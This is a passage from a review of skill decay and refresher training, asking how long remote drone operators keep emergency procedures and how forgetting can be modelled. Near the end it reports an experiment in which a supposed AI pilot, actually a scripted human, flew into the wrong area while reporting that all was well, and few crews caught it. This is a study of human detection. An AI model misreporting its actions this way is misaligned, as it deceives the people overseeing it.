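Some organisations can't manage monthly practice. *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* distinguishes short, frequent maintenance training from longer booster training, which comes after a skill has begun to fade. It cites a study in which a half-day booster nine months after a newborn resuscitation course improved performance at 15 months. In the mechanical CPR study reviewed by Oskar and colleagues, a refresher at four months helped staff start the device faster at six months.

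Another approach is to test everyone and retrain those who fail. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe a study in which Castellvi trained 42 surgical residents to a fixed standard on two knots used in keyhole surgery. After six to eight months, 86% needed retraining on the harder knot and 55% on the easier one. At the next test, 11 to 14 months after the original training, 48% needed retraining on the harder knot and 40% on the easier one. The residents probably forgot less after relearning the skill.

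Refreshers aren't always necessary. In another study from the same review, 19 orthopaedic residents practised a knee repair 12 times over three weeks. Some then practised monthly, some once after three months and some not at all. After six months no group had got worse, though with about six people in each, a moderate loss would have been hard to detect.

#### Asking people when they need one

Aircrew who fly over water learn to escape from a helicopter that has sunk and turned upside down. Bottenheft, Oprins and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Assessed Preferred Retraining Intervals of Helicopter Underwater Egress Training (HUET)*, asked 132 Dutch military aircrew how competent they felt and how often they wanted to retrain. Maritime crews, who retrained every year, favoured intervals of up to 22 months. The other crews, who retrained every three years, favoured intervals of up to 33 months.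 Both groups wanted a shorter gap before the first refresher than between later ones.

Maritime aircrew felt less knowledgeable and less confident the longer it had been since their last course, but nobody tested whether they could still escape. The private pilots in the FAA study were poor judges of which tasks they had forgotten, and these aircrew may be no better. The interval they preferred between courses may also partly reflect the schedule they were used to. The survey can show what crews will accept, but it can't establish a safe interval.

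### Overlearning and spacing

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. Main and Anderson cite older research in which how much skill people lost depended largely on the amount of overlearning and the complexity of the task. Trainees in the video intubation study had to complete the checklist perfectly twice in a row, and they kept the skill for six months. MITRE (2021) describes a 1962 experiment in which people retained a complex tracking task extremely well and got worse only after 14 months. Their skill level at the end of training affected retention more than the type of training did.

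None of this shows how much extra practice a remote operator would need. Tracking is a continuous task, which people may relearn as they do it, and doubling the Illinois students' training did not clearly reduce their loss on emergency steps. Overlearning probably helps mainly by giving people a higher starting point, so they take longer to fall below the standard.

The evidence on spacing is strongest for memorising words and facts. In *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (2006), Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues pooled 317 experiments and found that the best gap between study sessions grew with the time until the final test. But they note an earlier meta-analysis in which longer gaps brought smaller benefits for skills such as typing and gymnastics.

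De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe a surgical trial with 145 medical students in which those who trained once a day did better than those who trained three times a day, and were still ahead six months later. In a smaller trial with 24 surgical interns, weekly and monthly sessions worked equally well. It seems wise to avoid cramming, but there is little evidence that spreading initial training over months would help people remember an emergency procedure for longer.

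### Restarting a simulated plant

The closest match to a console procedure comes from process control. For Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters on a screen. Each of three experiments had 80 students and a different version of the task:

- **Fixed sequence:** 13 steps in order, within three minutes.
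- **Branching sequence:** the same 13 steps, then one of two sets of four steps, depending on a temperature.
- **Parallel sequences:** the 13 steps, plus a second short procedure whenever a tank became too full or too empty.

The students trained for two hours. A week later, one group did four practice runs with the manual, another did a single run as a test, a third rehearsed the steps on a computer without running the plant, and a fourth had no refresher. A week after that, everyone had to start the plant without help, and only the first attempt counted. The table shows mistakes as a percentage of those possible, at the end of training and at the final test.

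| Refresher | Fixed | Branching | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 20 → 26 | 13 → 35 | 24 → 35 |
| Test | 20 → 39 | 20 → 60 | 27 → 48 |
| Rehearsal | 22 → 42 | 17 → 60 | 20 → 43 |
| None | 11 → 53 | 25 → 67 | 27 → 64 |

Without a refresher, the students made mistakes on more than half of the possible items after two weeks. Their output of purified gas fell from 337 litres to 83 on the fixed sequence, and from 396 litres to 19 on the branching one.

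These figures exaggerate the forgetting somewhat, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four runs at the end of training with a single run later. The students were also novices with two hours of training, and a professional who had drilled a procedure for weeks would surely do better. But an operator who can complete a procedure on the last day of a short course may not manage it a fortnight later.

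Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than a test. By contrast, Karpicke (2025) finds that tests have strong and lasting benefits for learning facts. However, the practice group ran the plant four times with a manual while the test group ran it once, so the comparison also reflects how much each group practised. Frank and Kluge suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, though they give a time of about 30 minutes for both.

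Forgetting the procedure also seemed to take attention away from the rest of the job. The students were supposed to check a tank level every 50 seconds during the start-up. On the fixed sequence, those without a refresher made an average of 1.9 of the three checks at the end of training and 0.3 two weeks later. The practice group's average fell from 1.8 to 1.2. A remote operator who is struggling to remember the next step may likewise stop watching where the aircraft is going.

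Less evidence comes from real plants. *What should I do now?* describes a field study in which 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. The paper notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

Plants also differ from aircraft. Industrial processes respond slowly to the operator and have many variables that affect one another (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000). A plant operator may have several minutes to look up a forgotten step, but the operator of an aircraft that is about to land does not.

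#### Does the refresher have to be hands-on?

An online refresher could avoid the expense of simulator time. Parthey and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to a 90-minute online refresher or a simulated one, three months after a newborn resuscitation course. Three months after the refresher, those who had completed it scored 45 out of 60 in the online group and 47 in the simulator group. The plausible difference was within the five-point limit the researchers had set in advance. More people completed the online version (80% against 66%).

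The result is promising but doesn't show that either refresher worked, because no group went without one. The online group could also use the material repeatedly until a month before the test, whereas the simulator group had a single session. In the plant experiments, rehearsing without operating the controls helped less reliably. On the branching task, the students who had rehearsed produced less than one litre on average, compared with 160 litres for those who had done a test run.

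### What a checklist can replace

A checklist can largely replace the need to remember steps. The private pilots' performance barely declined on the pre-takeoff check, the one task they did with a list. But that check is routine, done on the ground without time pressure, and practised on every flight. None of the refresher trials here compared people with and without a checklist after a long gap.

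Prompts can also help with things that people find hard to judge. In Oermann's trial, the students nearly always placed their hands correctly, but at first they did fewer than half of their compressions at the right speed. In one study in Lee's review, veterinary students kept a more accurate rate by using a mental metronome. For a remote operator, the equivalent might be an on-screen countdown to when she must cut the link.

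Before using a checklist, the operator has to realise that something has happened and choose the right list. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that tools which direct learners' attention to the relevant information can help during initial training. A good alert could direct an operator's attention in a similar way during a real emergency, but the crew at Kanoya overlooked a loud beep and a red warning.

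Students doing the branching plant task had to make a simple choice of this kind, reading a temperature and picking the matching steps. Even those who had practised a week earlier made 35% of the possible mistakes, compared with 26% on the fixed sequence. The branching task was also longer, so the choice may not explain the whole difference. Newborn resuscitation also requires repeated checks. Parthey and colleagues found that 60 of 74 teams failed to reassess the baby at the right intervals, three months after most of them had been due a refresher.

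In the invented example used earlier, 70% of operators recognise a real lost link in time and 85% of those can complete the procedure from memory, so about 60% succeed. A checklist that raised the 85% to 95% would increase overall success only to about 67%, because it would not help the 30% who had not recognised the problem.

Some emergencies also leave no time to read a checklist. The crew at Kanoya had less than 30 seconds to match the throttle or disconnect the ground station. Operators have to know such actions by heart. If practice time is limited, it is probably best spent on recognising the emergency and taking the first action, with the checklist covering the slower steps that follow.

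## Models that predict when a skill will fall below standard

Several research groups have built models that predict when a skill will fall below standard, based on a few early scores or the nature of the task. Training managers can use these predictions to decide when operators should practise, since few organisations can afford to test everyone each month. The predictions depend heavily on the shape of the forgetting curve the modeller chooses, and it is often impossible to tell from early scores which shape is right.

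### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose 80% of operators can complete a lost-link procedure one month after training, and 60% can after six months. (These figures are invented.) Researchers commonly describe forgetting with one of three equations:

- Linear: R = a − b × t
- Exponential: R = a × e^(−k × t)
- Power law: R = a × t^(−p)

R is the percentage of operators who can still complete the procedure, t is the number of months since training, e is the constant 2.718, a sets the height of the curve, and b, k and p set the rate of loss. On the straight line, R falls by b percentage points every month. On the exponential curve, R falls by the same fraction of its current value every month (about 5.6% here). On the power law, R falls by the same fraction each time t doubles (about 10.5% here), so the decline keeps slowing.

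All three curves pass exactly through both points, but they soon separate:

| | Fitted equation | 12 months | 24 months | Falls to 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84 − 4t | 36% | below zero | 8.5 months |
| Exponential | 84.7 × e^(−0.0575t) | 42% | 21% | 9.2 months |
| Power law | 80 × t^(−0.161) | 54% | 48% | 18.7 months |

A manager who wants at least half the operators to be ready would schedule a refresher at eight or nine months using the linear or exponential curve, but could wait a year and a half using the power law. An extra test at three months would hardly help to choose between the curves, because they predict that 72%, 71% and 67% of operators would still be ready. Telling the exponential curve from the power law at that point would require testing roughly 900 people. A test at 12 months would be much more informative, but operators would have to go a year without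 a refresher.

We can test each curve against the study of medical students' CPR described earlier, in which average retention was 90% after one month and 74% after 18 months. We fit the curve to those two results, then compare its predictions for later months with what happened.

| Months since training | Measured | Linear | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62% | 63% | 64% | 71% |
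| 42 | 61% | 51% | 56% | 70% |

The straight line's prediction is almost exactly right at 30 months but ten points too low at 42 months, while the power law's prediction is nine points too high at both times. Nobody could have known at 18 months which curve would be more accurate.

*Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* (Stothard and Nicholson, 2001), a review for the Australian Army, found strong support in psychology for the power law. But most of that support comes from memory tests, such as recalling words, and it is uncertain how well the results carry over to complex tasks. The review also cites a reanalysis of 205 data sets in which two other curves, in which forgetting also slows over time, fitted just as well. The power law is also mathematically flawed because it gives an infinite level of skill at t = 0.

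Studies of tasks closer to flying have found forgetting curves of several shapes. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment on simulated space missions in which the loss grew linearly with the retention interval. In a 1973 study of 15 naval pilots making simulated carrier landings, those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, but those away for two years did no worse than those away for one. In the space-vehicle study by Sitterley and Berge, procedural performance was much worse after one month and sharply worse again at four, which doesn't fit any of the three curves. Using one shape for every task therefore seems unwise.

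The choice between linear and exponential forgetting also affects how much training time to budget. Stothard and Nicholson ran a simple simulation that started training whenever proficiency fell below a minimum and stopped it at a maximum. With linear forgetting, keeping people at a low level took about as much training time as keeping them at a high one. With exponential forgetting, doubling the required level more than doubled the training time. They made up the curves for illustration, so the results show only how much the assumption matters.

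### What averaging does to the shape

Most retention curves are averages over many people, and an average can have a shape that no individual's forgetting has. Suppose half of a group loses 39% of its remaining skill every month and the other half loses 5%. Each person follows an exponential curve, but the group average falls by 22% in the first month and by only 5% in the thirteenth. The average slows down much as a power law does, even though each person keeps forgetting at a constant rate. This happens because the fast forgetters have almost no skill left after a year, so further decline in the average comes almost entirely from the slow ones.

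Averaging can also produce a straight line. An operator who forgets one essential step may go from passing to failing overnight. If those failures are spread evenly across a year, the group's pass rate declines steadily even though no individual's performance did. Mixing tasks has the same effect as mixing people, which may partly explain why Tatel found straight lines in his pooled data.

Stothard and Nicholson note that averaging doesn't fully explain why the power law fits, because researchers who allowed for averaging still found that the power law fitted some data best. Even so, a refresher date based on the average would be much too late for half the invented group and earlier than necessary for the rest. After three months, the group has kept an average of 54% of its skill, but the fast forgetters have kept 23% and the slow ones 86%.

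### Predicting from the task: the US Army's User's Decision Aid

The US Army wanted predictions for tasks on which it had no retention data. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) describes a method for trainers, the User's Decision Aid, which bases its predictions on the features of the task. A trainer answers up to ten multiple-choice questions, and each answer earns points. A table converts the total into the percentage of soldiers who should still be able to do the task correctly after each week up to 26 weeks, or each month up to a year. A higher total means slower forgetting.

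The table below lists the points and gives plausible ratings for a lost-link procedure with more than ten steps, done from memory or with a very good checklist. In both cases the operator has very little time.

| Question | Points available | From memory | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a job or memory aid? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| How good is the aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | skip | 25 |
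| How many steps? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Must the steps follow a set order? | None 10, all 5, some 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the steps themselves show whether you are doing them correctly? | All 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Is there a time limit? | None 40, easy to meet 35, difficult 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How much thinking does it need? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 3 | 3 |
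| How many facts must you memorise? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more 0 | 13 | 18 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | None to remember 34, not hard 31, somewhat 12, very 0 | 12 | 31 |
| How much fine motor skill? | Considerable 16, very great 3, none 2, a little 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **41** | **91** |

An excellent aid lets the trainer skip the three questions about steps, because the soldier no longer has to remember the steps. Relaxing the time limit so that the operator had plenty of time would raise the total with the checklist from 91 to 126.

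Stothard and Nicholson report that for a task scoring 120, the aid predicts that 45% of people can still do it correctly after two weeks. In the manual's worked example, the prediction for a task scoring 140 is 36% after 16 weeks. Both versions of the urgent procedure score below 120, so the aid would predict that fewer than half the operators could do it correctly after two weeks.

That looks too pessimistic for trained professionals, partly because the aid counts people as successful only if they do every step correctly. If an operator has a 95% chance of remembering each of 20 steps, independently of the others, she will miss only one step on average, but her chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A procedure can therefore score poorly on the aid even when people remember most of it. Whether that is too strict depends on which step they miss.

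#### How accurate is it?

*Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes the three-year project behind the aid. In the final year, the researchers trained about 140 artillery soldiers on 22 tasks and tested them at two-month intervals. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was around 0.90, very high for research on skill decay.

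A high correlation shows that the aid ranked the tasks well, but the predicted percentages could still be wrong. If the aid predicted 70%, 50% and 30% for three tasks and the soldiers scored 85%, 70% and 55%, the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet every prediction would be at least 15 points too low. The aid's actual predictions seem to have been too low in a similar way. According to Stothard and Nicholson, soldiers retained more than the aid predicted, and the gap grew with the retention interval. They knew of only one study that had compared the aid's predictions with actual results, and that study came from the project that built the aid.

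They also criticise the aid for ignoring how well people first learned the task. It gives the same prediction for a soldier who has managed the task once as for one who has practised it for a month. The project's own results only partly support this criticism, because extra training had no consistent effect on the artillery soldiers' performance. But there may have been too little extra training to make a difference. In the project's first year, for example, it meant doing a task correctly three times instead of once.

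The aid's predictions of retention for console work may also be too low. In *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills*, Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues (2007) trained 54 infantry captains for two days on a digital command system. After eight weeks without practice, the captains had forgotten about 10% of their operating skills, and some tasks showed almost no loss. This suggests that menu-based skills don't always fade quickly, but it doesn't show that a lost-link procedure would last as well, because diagnosing an emergency under time pressure is a different task from operating a system.

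Employers of remote operators would probably find the aid most useful for deciding which procedures to refresh first. It could also show where a better checklist or a simpler sequence would help most. Its percentages aren't a safe basis for setting a date for refresher training. Trainers also have to rate a task as it would be tested, so the prediction doesn't cover whether the operator would notice the emergency.

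### Predicting from a person's own record

The User's Decision Aid gives everyone in a unit the same curve. The Predictive Performance Equation, which Tiffany Jastrzembski, Matthew Walsh, Kevin Gluck and colleagues developed, uses the dates and scores of a person's own practice sessions. Its core is a single quantity, the strength of the skill:

M = N^c × T^(−d)

M is the strength, and N is the number of practice sessions so far. The constant c is small, so each extra session adds less than the one before. T is the average age of the sessions, with recent ones counting for more, so strength falls as time passes. The exponent d is the rate of decay, and it depends on how far apart the sessions were:

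d = b + m × (average of 1 / ln(lag + e))

Here lag is the time between one session and the next, ln is the natural logarithm, b is the lowest possible rate of decay, and m sets how much spacing matters. Long gaps make the average small, which makes d small and slows later forgetting. A final equation converts strength into expected performance:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − M) / s))

P is expected performance, from 0 to 1. It is one half when M equals the threshold τ, and s controls how abruptly P changes around that point.

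In an invented example, two operators each practise three times, the first on consecutive days and the second at 30-day intervals. With time in days, c = 0.1, b = 0.05 and m = 0.3, d is 0.28 for the first operator and 0.14 for the second. Six months after the last session, the strength of the skill is 0.26 for the first operator and 0.54 for the second. The second operator's skill is about twice as strong, even though the monthly sessions are older on average.

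The size of this advantage depends entirely on m, which must be estimated from data. The evidence that spacing helps is strongest for words and facts and weaker for hands-on skills, so a value of m estimated from vocabulary learning could overstate the benefit of spaced practice for an emergency procedure.

To make a forecast, an analyst fits the model's unknown values to a person's past scores and calculates when P will fall below the standard. This works best when there are many scores. If a remote operator has practised a contingency only twice, the analyst can't tell whether she forgets quickly or learned it poorly at first, because quite different curves will fit her scores. The analyst would then have to borrow values from other operators, which would bring the forecast closer to a group average.

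An equation can closely fit past scores and still forecast poorly. Stothard and Nicholson make the general point that a flexible enough equation can fit almost any plausible result. A fair way to check a forecast for an individual is to predict the person's score before they are tested, then see whether the equation was more accurate than assuming that everyone declines at the average rate.

#### A trial with five air traffic controllers

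ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tried to apply a broader model to military controllers in the Netherlands. In that model, experience sets the basic curve, with novices declining soonest. The quality of training, the type of task, personal factors and conditions on the day then raise or lower it.

Five controllers handled busy traffic in a simulator. At the end of the session the instrument landing system failed, so they had to guide an aircraft down by radar, which controllers seldom do in real life. Those who performed below standard had to retrain, and the others could practise if they wished. All five came back two to four months later. Instructors marked them out of ten.

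| Controller | Background | Busy traffic, first test | Busy traffic, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Instructor, novice level | 7 | 5 |
| B | Instructor, expert level | 5 | 7 |
| C | Student | 7 | 6 |
| D | Recently licensed | 7 | 7 |
| E | Recently licensed | 8 | 6 |

The average mark across all the skills that instructors assessed was 7.0 in both tests, but individual marks changed a lot, and the changes partly cancelled out. Controller B had not handled busy traffic for 18 months before the first test, retrained for five sessions, and did better on the second. Controller A had also been away for 18 months but passed the first test, then fell below standard three and a half months after the last practice.

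A controller can also pass a test despite having lost some skill. Controller A's radar approach took 31 instructions, compared with an average of 16, but the instructor still passed it. Eye-tracking showed that A was scanning a smaller part of the screen than before. Measures like these might reveal a decline before the marks do, although the eye-tracker often lost the controllers' gaze, and A had slept badly the night before.

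ten Hove and colleagues conclude that controllers with intermediate or expert experience should show no decay for at least four months. The evidence for this is very thin. The two intermediate controllers were working throughout, and the only expert had just retrained. One of the intermediates also dropped from 8 to 6 on busy traffic. The researchers themselves say that retention modelling isn't ready for use, which seems a better guide to what five people can show.

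### Why one model gives a half-life of only 48 days

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, needed a rate of forgetting for a theory about how people lose skills to tools. He took the overall trend from the 1998 meta-analysis and fitted this curve:

d = −A × (1 − e^(−m × t))

Here d is the standardized mean difference, t is the number of days without practice, A is the total loss eventually approached, and m is the rate of approach. This m is unrelated to the m in the Predictive Performance Equation. The curve drops quickly at first and then levels off at −A. The half-life, the time taken to reach half the total loss, is ln 2 / m, or about 0.693 / m. Krakauer's fit gives a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones.

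Krakauer's half-lives are much shorter than the half-loss times in Tatel's meta-analysis, which run from about 6.5 to 13 months, but the two measure different things. Tatel's times are how long people take to lose half of what they gained in training, while Krakauer's half-life is how long they take to lose half of what they will eventually lose, which could be a much smaller amount. Suppose training raises a skill by two standard deviations and people eventually lose one. With a half-life of 48 days, they lose half a standard deviation in the first 48 days, which is a quarter of the training gain, and they never lose more than half of that gain.

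The shape of the curve also affects when to schedule refresher training. On Krakauer's curve, more than 99% of the eventual loss happens within a year if the half-life is 48 days, and about 91% if it is 106 days. Tatel's lines keep falling at the same rate for the whole two years. An organisation relying on Krakauer's curve would refresh cognitive skills within weeks and expect little further loss in the second year. One relying on Tatel's lines could wait longer but would expect as much loss in the second year as in the first.

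Krakauer's half-lives follow the summary trend in the 1998 analysis but don't fit its uneven detailed results well. With a 48-day half-life, less than 10% of the eventual loss would occur in the first week. But the 1998 table shows an average loss of 1.01 in the first week, which is already most of the loss it shows after a year.

It is also uncertain whether cognitive skills fade about twice as fast. The 1998 analysis found a larger average loss on cognitive tasks, but this could mean that people eventually lose more of these skills, without losing them any sooner. The half-lives are therefore a weak basis for setting a refresher schedule.

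In Krakauer's wider theory, people build competence through the steps they do themselves and lose it through the steps they hand to a tool. In his model, a well-trained person stays competent until the tool is available about 87% of the time that it could be. After a collapse, competence returns only once availability falls below about 38%. If this held for remote operators, slightly reducing the automation would do little to restore a lost skill. But both thresholds depend on parameter values he chose, and no study has yet tested for a gap between them in one group of people.

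### How much skill to hold in reserve

A forecast helps only if the organisation can act on it in time. An operator who fails a check may have to wait months for a simulator, and her skill keeps declining meanwhile. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation must already have to stay above a minimum until new training takes effect:

starting stock = required level / q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training first counts. In their example, people lose 10% of their skill per period, so q is 0.9, training takes four periods, and the required level is 1. The starting stock is then 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

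| Skill at each period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Starting at 1.372 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Someone who starts exactly at the standard falls below it after one period. For a delay of four periods, the exponent is three because new training takes place at period 4, so the calculation only has to allow for the three losses before it.

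Gan and Gan made up the 10% loss and did not specify the length of a period, so 1.372 isn't an estimate for any real job. The formula also relies on the assumption that forgetting is exponential. If most of the loss comes soon after training, as under a power law, an operator needs a large reserve in the first weeks and a much smaller one later.

A reserve of this size may be impossible on an ordinary test. The invented 20-step test from earlier had a pass mark of 16. If scores fell by 10% a month, an operator facing a four-month delay would need to start at 16 × 1.372, or about 22 steps, which is more than the test contains. With a perfect starting score, she would have 18 after one month, 16.2 after two and 14.6 after three, so new training would have to take effect by the third month. Overlearning might provide extra margin, but the manager couldn't confirm it from the scores because they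 stop at 20.

Measuring the loss rate is difficult too. In one example, Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too imprecise to detect a 15% loss over a single period. Few remote operators will face 200 simulated contingencies in one assessment, so an organisation would need to combine results from many operators or wait longer between tests.

Scheduled refresher training reduces the reserve of skill that an operator needs above the standard. If the standard is a skill level of 1 and operators lose 10% in each period, refreshers that add 0.1 per period exactly replace the loss, and the operator stays at the standard without any reserve. Retraining people after they fail a check doesn't reduce the reserve they need, because they may face a real emergency before they are retrained.

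## What has been studied in remote operators themselves

A forecast of skill decay helps only if it covers the right skill, and most of the evidence so far comes from other jobs. Two documents set out what remote operators have to do when something goes wrong. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes a three-day NASA course for people who fly small drones beyond anyone's line of sight, with no safety pilot on site. The FAA's *A10* (2017), written for the agency by the university research alliance ASSURE, recommends minimum procedures for a single pilot controlling one single-engine, fixed-wing aircraft that weighs more than 55 pounds.

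### What the operator must do in each contingency

NASA's drone has eight rotors and two control links, one through a workstation and one through a tablet on the mobile phone network. Its software can avoid other aircraft and pick an emergency landing site. The table combines information from the two documents. NASA sets the 15-second figure, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Contingency | What the aircraft does alone | What the operator must do | Time to act | Can a checklist help? |
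|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two control links lost | Stays in contact through the other link | Move to the backup station and command a return | Command due after 15 seconds | Only afterwards, for troubleshooting |
| Both links lost | Flies a preset route | Track it on a separate display and tell others where it is going | Minutes | Yes |
| Satellite navigation lost | Descends to land, but may drift | Find its position from radar, then let it land or cut the motors | The length of the descent | Partly |
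| Detect-and-avoid system misses another aircraft | Carries on along its route | Spot the other aircraft, then descend or land | Up to about three minutes | Hardly |
| Detect-and-avoid system responds badly | Climbs or descends, perhaps towards a boundary | Decide whether to override it | Seconds | Hardly |
| Motor or engine failure | Stays controllable with eight rotors, can glide with wings | Recognise the fault and choose where to land | Seconds to minutes | Partly |
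| Battery failing | Can pick an emergency site on request | Recognise the rapid voltage drop and bring the aircraft down | Until the charge runs out | Partly |
| Landing site closed | Can change emergency site if its camera sees movement | Check the site, then wait, divert or land elsewhere | Until reserves run low | Yes |
| Several aircraft affected at once | Each follows its own program | Decide which needs help first | Depends on the number | Neither document has one |

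If one link fails, the operator has to notice, change stations and command a return. She has less to do if both fail, because she can't command the aircraft and her job is to follow it and keep other people informed. Under FAA procedures, the pilot gives air traffic control the aircraft's last known altitude, heading and location, its destination and the route it should now fly. A written list would cover most of these items.

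A navigation failure is harder to handle. The drone starts to descend by itself, but the wind can carry it towards the edge of its permitted area. The operator has to work out its position from other displays and decide whether to let it land or cut the motors so that it falls. NASA allows flights in steady winds of up to 12 knots. At that speed, the drone would drift about 20 feet every second, or 200 feet if the operator hesitated for ten seconds.

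The three-minute figure for traffic is also an estimate. NASA monitors the airspace for five nautical miles around its test range, and a light aircraft flying at 100 knots would cover that distance in three minutes. An operator who first noticed the aircraft halfway through that distance would have 90 seconds before it reached the range.

NASA also requires that the drone be able to land within two minutes, made up of a 30-second buffer, 43 seconds of cruising and 47 seconds of descent. If the operator has to start the landing herself, she probably has only the buffer in which to notice the problem and decide what to do.

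The FAA document calls for published lost-link troubleshooting procedures that the pilot can reach at the control station, and for a standard emergency checklist that covers ditching and deliberate flight termination. For some emergencies, including loss of control, the pilot must know the procedure as well as have it to hand. The section on avoiding traffic doesn't call for a checklist, which makes sense because the pilot would have little time to read one.

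The ASSURE team compared procedures from nine manufacturers and found that those for lost links and troubleshooting appeared deficient. They also noted that the person in charge during the cruise might not be current, or even certified, to land the aircraft in an emergency. An uncertified operator may never have learned to land the aircraft, which is a different problem from forgetting how.

Three qualified Army operators worked through the researchers' own procedures in simulators to check them. The operators triggered the faults themselves, so they always knew what was coming. The exercise could therefore show that a person can carry out the steps at a console, but not whether anyone would remember them or recognise the fault.

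Neither document covers several aircraft in trouble at once, although a mobile network failure or a closed landing site could easily cause that. If one operator supervised five drones and each needed a minute of her attention, the fifth would wait four minutes, twice as long as NASA allows for a complete landing.

### Which of these tasks have retention data

The studies described so far cover some of these tasks much better than others.

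| What the operator must do | Closest task with retention data | Result | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change stations and command a return | Starting a simulated plant from memory | Mistakes rose from 11% to 53% in two weeks without a refresher | Fair, but the students were novices |
| Tell air traffic control | Private pilots' radio calls | 100% correct at certification, 87% at 16 months | Good |
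| Choose an emergency landing site | Private pilots' forced landings | 95% at certification, 74% at 8 months | Fair |
| Recognise a failing motor or battery | Private pilots' engine failures | 92% at certification, 88% at 8 months | Poor, since a pilot on board can hear and feel the engine |
| Find the aircraft's position without the usual display | 747 pilots navigating by radio beacon | 15 of 16 made an error, with no earlier score to compare | Poor |
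| Decide which of several aircraft to help first | Five air traffic controllers in busy traffic | Marks went both up and down after two to four months | Very poor |
| Notice an aircraft that the drone has missed | None | | No good match |
| Judge whether an automatic avoidance manoeuvre is enough | None | | No good match |
| Decide to destroy the aircraft | None | | No good match |

The three tasks with no match are all judgements that the operator may have to make in seconds, with little help from a checklist. Giving them the same retention curve as radio calls would be a mistake. Skill at them could fade faster, because ordinary shifts offer little practice, or it could last well if it depends mostly on general understanding of the aircraft. The existing studies don't show which is more likely.

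For the set procedures, a gap of years is the more worrying possibility. After such a gap, emergency doctors had lost all the benefit of their training in child resuscitation. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, apparently the original study, reports that performance fell by 15% in the first six months, then levelled off before the final drop. It compared different groups of doctors, who may have differed in ability, so the plateau is less certain than the eventual loss.

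The untrained doctors in that study also checked the patient's pulse faster than anyone else. Newly trained doctors took longer but managed the case more completely, so speed was again a poor measure of skill.

### Tests of people flying simulated drones

At least one experiment has measured what happens when drone crews stop practising. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019), a conference talk by a psychologist at Arizona State University, summarises it. The experimenters put 117 people into 39 crews of three to fly simulated reconnaissance missions. In each crew, one person flew the aircraft, one worked the camera and one planned the route. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions, took a break of 3 to 5 weeks or 10 to 13 weeks, and flew three more. About half the crews had the same members after the break, and the experimenters mixed up the members of the rest.

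| Crew after the break | 3 to 5 weeks | 10 to 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same members | No loss | Worse |
| New members | Worse | Worse |

The top row is the most useful for estimating skill decay, because those crews had no new colleagues to get used to. It suggests that performance held up for about a month but was lower at about three months. Each group had only nine or ten crews, though, and the slides give no scores, so we can't tell how large the losses were or compare them with Tatel's lines.

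The crews' knowledge didn't change over the break, even where their performance fell, so a written quiz would have missed the loss here too.

This experiment did measure retention after a period without practice on the task, but it is limited evidence about emergency procedures. The score depended mainly on how many targets a crew photographed accurately. Crew members had also flown less than three and a half hours of missions before the break, so trained professionals might keep their skills for longer. Any loss of crew coordination would also not apply to an operator working alone.

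Cooke describes a later experiment that did include failures. Two-person crews worked over ten missions with a pilot they believed was an AI but who was an experimenter following a script. They overcame 65% of failures in their displays and 64% of failures by the supposed AI. Only 41% of crews overcame a simulated attack in which the pilot flew into the wrong area while reporting that all was well. That would be nine of 22 crews, although the slides give the number of crews as 21 in one place and 22 in another.

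As the missions went on, the crews got better at handling display failures and worse at handling the AI's failures. Every crew had a similar gap of one or two weeks between the two sessions and kept encountering failures afterwards, so the experiment can't separate forgetting from learning. It suggests that practice with one kind of failure doesn't necessarily help with another. The attack was particularly hard to spot because the pilot's messages sounded normal. Similarly, a drone can look healthy on one display while another shows it drifting.

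### What NASA's instructors noticed

The most direct observation of real remote operators comes from the NASA course. Revesz and colleagues found that when two or three weeks passed between sessions, trainees had often forgotten parts of the earlier material and needed to repeat some of it. They report no scores, and only five people took the course.

The trainees already had two lower qualifications on the same kind of system, which makes their forgetting more surprising. But they were halfway through the course and hadn't yet reached its standard, so two or three weeks isn't a good estimate of how long a qualified operator could go without practice before forgetting.

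NASA requires its qualified operators to meet a 90-day currency rule, and 90 days is four to six times as long as the gaps that caused trouble in training. The paper doesn't say what an operator has to do to stay current. If ordinary flights are enough, an operator could meet the rule for years without repeating any emergency procedure, because NASA practises these emergencies only in the simulator.

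The course trains recognition better than many do, because trainees met nine emergencies in a random order and had to work out which one they were facing. All five trainees passed, and none had to repeat a scenario more than once. But they knew that something would go wrong in each run, and an instructor judged the results without a fixed scoring system. The researchers suggest measuring retention in future.

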